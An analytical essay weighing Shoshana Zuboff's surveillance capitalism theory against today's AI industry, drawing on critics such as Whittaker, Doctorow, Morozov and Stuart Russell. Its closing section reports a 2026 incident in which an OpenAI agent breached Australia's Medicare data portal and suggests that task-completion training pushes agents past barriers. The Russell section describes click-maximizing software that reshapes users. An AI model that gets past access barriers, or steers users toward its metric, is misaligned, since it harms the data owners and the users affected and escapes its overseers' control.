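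More seriously, businesses might pay to influence what agents do. An ad for a hotel makes a booking slightly more likely, but an agent with a credit card can make the booking itself. A hotel that paid to be the agent's choice would therefore be buying something close to the "guaranteed outcomes" that Zuboff wrote about in 2019. Because the hotel would not need to persuade anyone, the small effects found in studies of political ads would be weak evidence about how well such payments work. OpenAI has already charged merchants for sales made through ChatGPT, under a checkout feature it launched in 2025, though it said the fee did not affect which products users saw. If a company let such fees influence its agents' choices, users would have trouble noticing, because they hand over these choices to avoid comparing the options themselves.

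### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The assets for sale included its users' conversations, and attorneys general from 42 states objected, TechSpot reported. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed court approval. Character.AI said user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

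This is a trade in personal data, but it isn't a behavioral futures market, because the buyer isn't paying for predictions. The buyer gets the conversations and the service that produced them, which in Zuboff's terms are the company's raw material and its factory. The price also does not suggest that the buyer expected the chats to be worth a fortune. It is about 3 percent of the company's former billion-dollar valuation, although lawsuits over the deaths of young users probably lowered the price.

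The sale does show a weakness in judging a company by what it does with data. Users chatted with their companions under one company's policies, and a different company will now decide how to use those chats. Under Zuboff's definition, the chats would not be surplus if the buyer used them only to keep the service running, but they would become surplus if it later used them to target ads, even if users did nothing more. An AI company that avoids surveillance capitalism today can therefore still accumulate the data for it.

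### Where AI's data and computers came from

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who is now president of the messaging service Signal, links AI to surveillance in a different way. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she points out that the techniques behind the AI boom of the 2010s were decades old, but more data and computing power had become available, and both were concentrated in a few large technology companies. In her account, these companies built their advantage through business models based on surveillance, and AI gave them a new way to profit from it. By this argument, AI could be a product of surveillance capitalism even if chatbots don't predict anyone's behavior and the companies now selling AI make their money in other ways.

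Her argument is stronger on computing power and money than on data. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto ran the experiment usually credited with starting the AI boom. They trained their image-recognition system on 1.2 million labeled pictures from the web, using two graphics cards made for video games. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 mostly on web pages and books. Neither project needed Google's logs of what people clicked on. But advertising paid for much of the work that followed the 2012 experiment, including the Google team that invented the transformer, the design today's language models depend on.

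Subscriptions do not end this dependence. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to buying at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so at least a third will go to these three companies. Some of what customers pay for an ad-free chatbot therefore goes to Google. Amazon and Microsoft fit Whittaker's account less well because they built their cloud businesses mainly on retail and software. Both also sell ads, however.

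### Customers who pay for work

In Zuboff's account, the exchange between Google and its users broke down once advertisers became the customers. The best argument against her claim is that much of this exchange returns when a company pays an AI developer to review contracts or write software. The company is both the user and the customer, and it can take its money elsewhere if the work is poor.

A large part of the AI business now comes from paying customers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic has 11,900 customers that each spend more than $100,000. King and colleagues found that developers usually exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees. These sales resemble Apple's device business, for which Zuboff mostly excused the company in 2019.

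The argument works less well for individuals. Anthropic's 2025 change to its training policy applied to both free and paid consumer plans, so paying a monthly fee does not give individuals the protection that businesses get by default. In February 2026, ChatGPT had about 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, according to IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Ads*. The other 94 percent or so use a helpful free service from a company looking for ways to pay for it, much as Google's users did in 2001.

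Sometimes an AI system analyzes the behavior of someone other than the paying customer. An employer might buy a system that reads its employees' messages and predicts who is about to quit. The employer would simply be paying the AI company for work, but the employees would have no part in that exchange, and the product would be a prediction of what they will do.

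## Whether the danger lies in ownership or in the systems themselves

Zuboff's claim about AI rests partly on how chatbots make money and partly on her argument that a few companies control the technology and answer to nobody. Many AI researchers worry more that an AI system will act against the intentions of the people who built or run it. If they are right, changing who owns AI would leave a serious danger in place.

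### The epistemic coup

In *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*, Zuboff (2021) argues that private companies have taken over decisions about who may know what, which she calls an epistemic coup. The essay, published in the New York Times about three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, describes the coup in four stages. Her 2022 paper, *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, revises these stages.

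| Stage | 2021 essay | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies claim the right to know about people's lives | Companies turn human behavior into a commodity; privacy collapses and false information spreads |
| 2 | Companies know far more about people than people can know themselves | A few companies control the data, computing power and researchers needed to produce knowledge |
| 3 | Algorithms spread and target false information for profit | Companies influence behavior remotely |
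| 4 | Private computer systems override democratic government | Companies dominate governments, and trust in society breaks down |

The main change is that false information moves from the third stage to the first. In the paper, Zuboff treats it as a direct result of collecting data on a huge scale, because a company that needs volume has little reason to care whether a post is true. Influence over behavior then gets its own stage.

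The paper also counts Apple and Microsoft among the surveillance capitalist giants, although in 2019 Zuboff had placed Apple mostly outside the category. She argues that companies with different business models can share the same economic logic. This lets the theory cover more of the AI industry but makes it harder to test, since how a company earns its revenue no longer determines whether it is a surveillance capitalist.

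### Who learns from the data

AI becomes central in the second stage. Data is worth little until machine learning finds patterns in it, so companies that already hold the data build or buy the means to analyze it. Zuboff draws on a 2021 study by Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, who describe "economies of learning," in which a company with more data learns more and gains a bigger advantage over competitors. The harm at this stage is epistemic inequality, the gap between what a person can know and what others can know about that person.

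Researchers have moved to the companies too. Zuboff reports that more than 211 AI professors took full-time or part-time industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. By 2016, 57 percent of American computer science PhD graduates were going into industry, and only 11 percent into tenure-track posts. Investment has also become more concentrated. Private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021, to $93.5 billion, but the number of newly funded AI companies fell from 1,051 in 2019 to 746 in 2021.

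These companies can then decide what researchers study. An academic Zuboff quotes says that a university might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might ask whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. The companies also decide who sees the results. Jacobides and his colleagues found that the companies prefer secrecy to patents, although their scientists publish most AI research papers. Both can be true because a paper can teach outsiders a method without giving them the data or computers to use it.

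Zuboff extends the argument to government, using the example of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and by her count 11 of its 13 ordinary members were technology executives. The commission kept its meetings and reports secret until a court ordered it to disclose them. In its interim report, the commission warned that the government depends on the commercial sector for AI, while the industry often sees government business as not worth the trouble.

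All of this is good evidence that AI research is concentrated in a few companies, but weaker evidence for Zuboff's claim that their dominance "wholly depends" on secretly collected data about people. OpenAI and Anthropic got to the front of the field mainly by using copied text and other companies' computers, rather than years of click logs.

At a 2024 event covered in Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* (2024), Zuboff said that training AI on copyrighted books, news and music is stealing. But her 2022 paper proposes abolishing secret collection, which would not cover published books because they are not secret.

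### The case for abolition

Zuboff's argument about AI has four steps:

1. Harms such as disinformation and the loss of privacy follow from what companies must do to turn human behavior into a commodity.
2. The companies' control over AI is another of these harms.
3. Treating the harms as separate crises, each with its own specialists and its own fix, is a "category error".
4. Governments should therefore abolish the source of all of them, the secret mass collection of data about people.

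In the second step, "control over AI" means control by the wrong people. AI safety researchers often use similar words for a different problem, whether anyone can control the system at all. Zuboff comes close to this problem in the 2021 essay when she writes that in the final stage "the machines know, and the systems decide", but she immediately adds that private capital directs them. The essay does not discuss AI systems escaping their owners' control or causing human extinction.

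The third step is the least convincing, because problems with the same cause can need different fixes. Even if a company's business model led it to release a faulty AI agent, someone would still have to work out how to make agents reliable.

Zuboff rejects regulation because she thinks it makes an unacceptable practice look acceptable. She writes that nobody would regulate child labor by letting a five-year-old work five hours a day. Her best evidence that regulation also fails in practice is a leaked 2021 document by Facebook engineers. They wrote that the company could not confidently promise to keep particular data from being used for a particular purpose, because it lacked control over its systems. They compared the problem to pouring a bottle of ink into a lake and trying to get it back. Facebook's advertising models used 15,000 features, and one of them, which recorded whether a user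 had moved away from their home city, drew on about 6,000 data tables.

The document shows that a company can lose control of its systems without any advanced AI. But it does not rule out effective regulation. The engineers also proposed a solution, to spend several years building systems that keep track of what the data means, and a strict law might have given Facebook a reason to build them.

Figures from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties suggest that weaker laws can help as well. The council studied real-time bidding, in which companies send out information about a person so that advertisers can bid to show them an ad. It found that this exposes the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, compared with 376 times for the average European. Zuboff reads the figures as evidence that privacy law reduces the practice without ending it. If European law accounts for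 the difference, however, it has cut the exposure in half. (Other differences between the two advertising markets may explain some of the gap.)

Abolition would not end all data collection. In the 2021 essay, Zuboff calls for laws that tie data collection to fundamental rights and data use to public service. She also wants to ban trade that rewards mass collection, as governments have banned markets in human organs.

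### Is monopoly the real cause?

Cory Doctorow, a writer and activist, agrees with Zuboff that surveillance is everywhere, but in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) he argues that it results from unchecked monopoly and that the companies are not especially good at manipulating behavior. The experiments on persuasion mostly support him about manipulation. If he is also right about monopoly, governments should start by making the companies smaller.

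In her 2021 essay, Zuboff answers a similar argument from Tim Wu, a legal scholar who compared Facebook to Standard Oil. In 1911 the Supreme Court split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Together they became worth more than the original, and several grew into giants. More importantly for Zuboff, the breakup did nothing about the damage from burning oil. She asks readers to imagine that the judges had understood climate change and still ruled only on unfair competition.

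Zuboff (2019) also argued that surveillance capitalism has spread too far to be identified with individual companies, or even with the technology sector. The bidding figures support this, since Google sends data about Americans to 4,698 other companies, few of which can be monopolies. Breaking up Google would leave most of those companies wanting the same data.

The oil comparison works less well for the second stage of her theory. A barrel of oil does the same damage whoever burns it, whereas the harm in the second stage is that knowledge gathers in a few companies. Splitting up those companies would address that harm directly, at least if the new companies competed and published more. Her theory therefore gives governments a better reason to use antitrust law against concentrated AI than against data collection.

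### Is it just capitalism?

Evgeny Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism's new clothes*, objects that Zuboff has merely given ordinary capitalism a new name. On this view, companies collect data for profit, as they do everything else. In her essay, Zuboff accepts that Google, Facebook and Amazon are "ruthless capitalists as well as ruthless surveillance capitalists", but she contrasts the old capitalism that people know with a new one "that knows us".

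Zuboff's distinction is useful for advertising because it identifies a practice that a law could ban while leaving most businesses alone. Morozov's view fits AI agents better. A company that sells coding tools by subscription may release an unsafe agent to beat a rival, and it would face that competitive pressure even if it had never collected any behavioral surplus.

Doctorow has since given his own explanation for the pressure at a Harvard event, which Larkin (2026) describes in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*. Investors typically value a mature company at 10 to 20 times its annual earnings, but a technology company at about twice that because they expect rapid growth. To keep its share price up, a technology company has to keep promising to take over new industries. Its most valuable employees receive part of their pay in stock, so they need investors to believe the promises.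 Doctorow sees AI as the latest of these promises. He doubts most of the alarm about AI and thinks talk of its power to change the world may distract people from real risks.

In *Capitalismo de vigilancia*, a critique published in Spanish in 2020, Rob Lucas asks why alarm about technology companies came so late. Barack Obama's campaigns were the first to gain a large advantage from data-heavy targeting of voters, yet elites became seriously worried only after the political upsets of 2016. Lucas suspects that people mind such power less when they identify with whoever holds it.

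Zuboff's call for abolition would apply no matter who benefits, which is a good answer in the case of campaigns. She also blames the state for helping to create the problem. She argues that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, US intelligence agencies wanted data that the law made it hard for them to collect themselves, so the government let companies collect it.

But her account of the pandemic supports Lucas. In 2020, Apple and Google built a system to warn people whose phones had been near an infected person's phone. Its decentralized design kept health authorities from getting data they wanted for tracking the disease. European governments asked Apple for changes, and Apple refused. Britain tried to build an app without the companies' system but switched to it in June after technical problems and criticism from privacy advocates.

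This is Zuboff's main example of the fourth stage, in which companies overrule elected governments. A data scientist who had worked on the system told her it was "always a governance play". Yet Apple and Google were limiting what governments could collect. Their power to do so came from owning the phones' operating systems, so a ban on secret data collection would not have removed it.

Zuboff takes the governments' side because a democratic state, unlike Apple, is accountable to its citizens. That is reasonable, but it means she objects to who controls the data as well as to its collection.

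### "Totalitarians-for-profit"

Zuboff used harsher language in her July 2026 essay for El País, whose headline calls the leaders of big technology companies "totalitarians-for-profit". In 2019 she had distinguished their power from totalitarian rule by terror.

The phrase alone does not show that she has abandoned the distinction. ElHuffPost's *Shoshana Zuboff, profesora emérita de Harvard* (2026) connects the phrase to the mass extraction of personal information, which was already the basis of her theory in 2019. "For profit" also implies that the motive is still commercial. She may mean that the companies' power now reaches as far as a totalitarian state's, though their methods differ.

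Zuboff had already moved in this direction in her 2022 paper. There she cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who observed that the Nazis stripped Jews of their legal status before killing them. Zuboff argues from this that people have rights only as long as a society can guarantee them, and that technology companies are weakening that society. She does not claim that the companies want to kill anyone.

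A more important change may be in whom she blames. In 2019 she called economics the puppet master. The summary introducing the 2026 essay instead blames "a group of corporate power brokers" for the collapse of democracy around the world. Better executives might solve the problem if the current ones are its cause, but they would face the same incentives if the cause is economic.

### When the goal is wrong

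Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries about some of the same products for a different reason. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that the usual way of building AI is flawed because people give a machine a fixed goal, which it then pursues in ways they didn't expect. One example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. If its goal is to get clicks, it can get more of them by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable, and Russell thinks that people with extreme views may be easier to predict.

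A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user clicks on 10 percent of the articles in a varied feed. At first the user clicks on only 8 percent of extreme articles, but after seeing 50 of them, the user gets a taste for them and clicks on 20 percent. Over 1,000 articles, the clicks would be:

- Varied feed: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100
- Extreme feed: (50 × 0.08) + (950 × 0.20) = 194

Software that maximizes only the chance of the next click will choose the varied feed, while software that maximizes clicks over all 1,000 articles will choose the extreme one, even if nobody at the company wanted that result. Russell's account therefore depends on how far ahead the software plans and on whether people's tastes really change this much. He reasons from how such software learns rather than from measurements on a real platform.

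This calculation doesn't involve money, so a public broadcaster that told its software to maximize clicks would get the same feed. Zuboff can reply that advertising explains why a company would choose clicks as the goal. It may also explain why the company keeps that goal after learning of the damage. She cites a Facebook researcher who found that 64 percent of the times people joined extremist groups, they did so because of the company's recommendation tools. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have found the groups anyway. According to Zuboff, Mark Zuckerberg later rejected internal proposals that would have reduced the spread of divisive and false content.

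Russell and Zuboff would also fix the problem differently. Russell wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it partly by observing what they do. Zuboff believes that only the person who has an experience should decide whether to share it, so she would presumably want such a machine to ask permission and serve only the person it observes. A company could build Russell's machine and still sell what it learned, or follow Zuboff's rules and still give its machine a bad goal.

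### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Surveillance capitalism does not seem to explain the breach itself. The breach offered OpenAI no obvious profit and gave the Australian government a reason to consider tougher rules. A more likely explanation is that developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. An agent that can finish a task only by getting past a barrier may try to do so if its training has not taught it which barriers to respect. Whether or not this happened in Australia, a publicly owned developer with no ads would face the same problem,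 because it would also want agents that complete tasks.

Ownership could still affect how often such faults cause harm. A company that needs to impress investors may give an agent internet access before testing it properly, while a public laboratory could wait. Ownership may also help explain why three months passed before the government knew, since a company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about a failure and Australians cannot vote out OpenAI's managers.

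Public ownership would not guarantee caution or openness, though. The US national security commission worked in secret, and it pressed for faster progress on military AI because it feared falling behind China. Zuboff would point out that technology executives dominated the commission and stood to gain from its advice. But a government without such advisers could also fear a rival's weapons.

At the 2024 Harvard event, Zuboff said that people are "never going to have AI for the public good" while a few companies own the whole market. She may be right that new owners are necessary, but the Australian case suggests they would not be enough.

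In her 2022 paper, Zuboff also argues that ending mass data collection would improve cybersecurity, because attackers would have less data to reach. That is probably true of advertising profiles. But a public health insurer needs records of its patients' care, so the data in the Medicare portal would still have been there.
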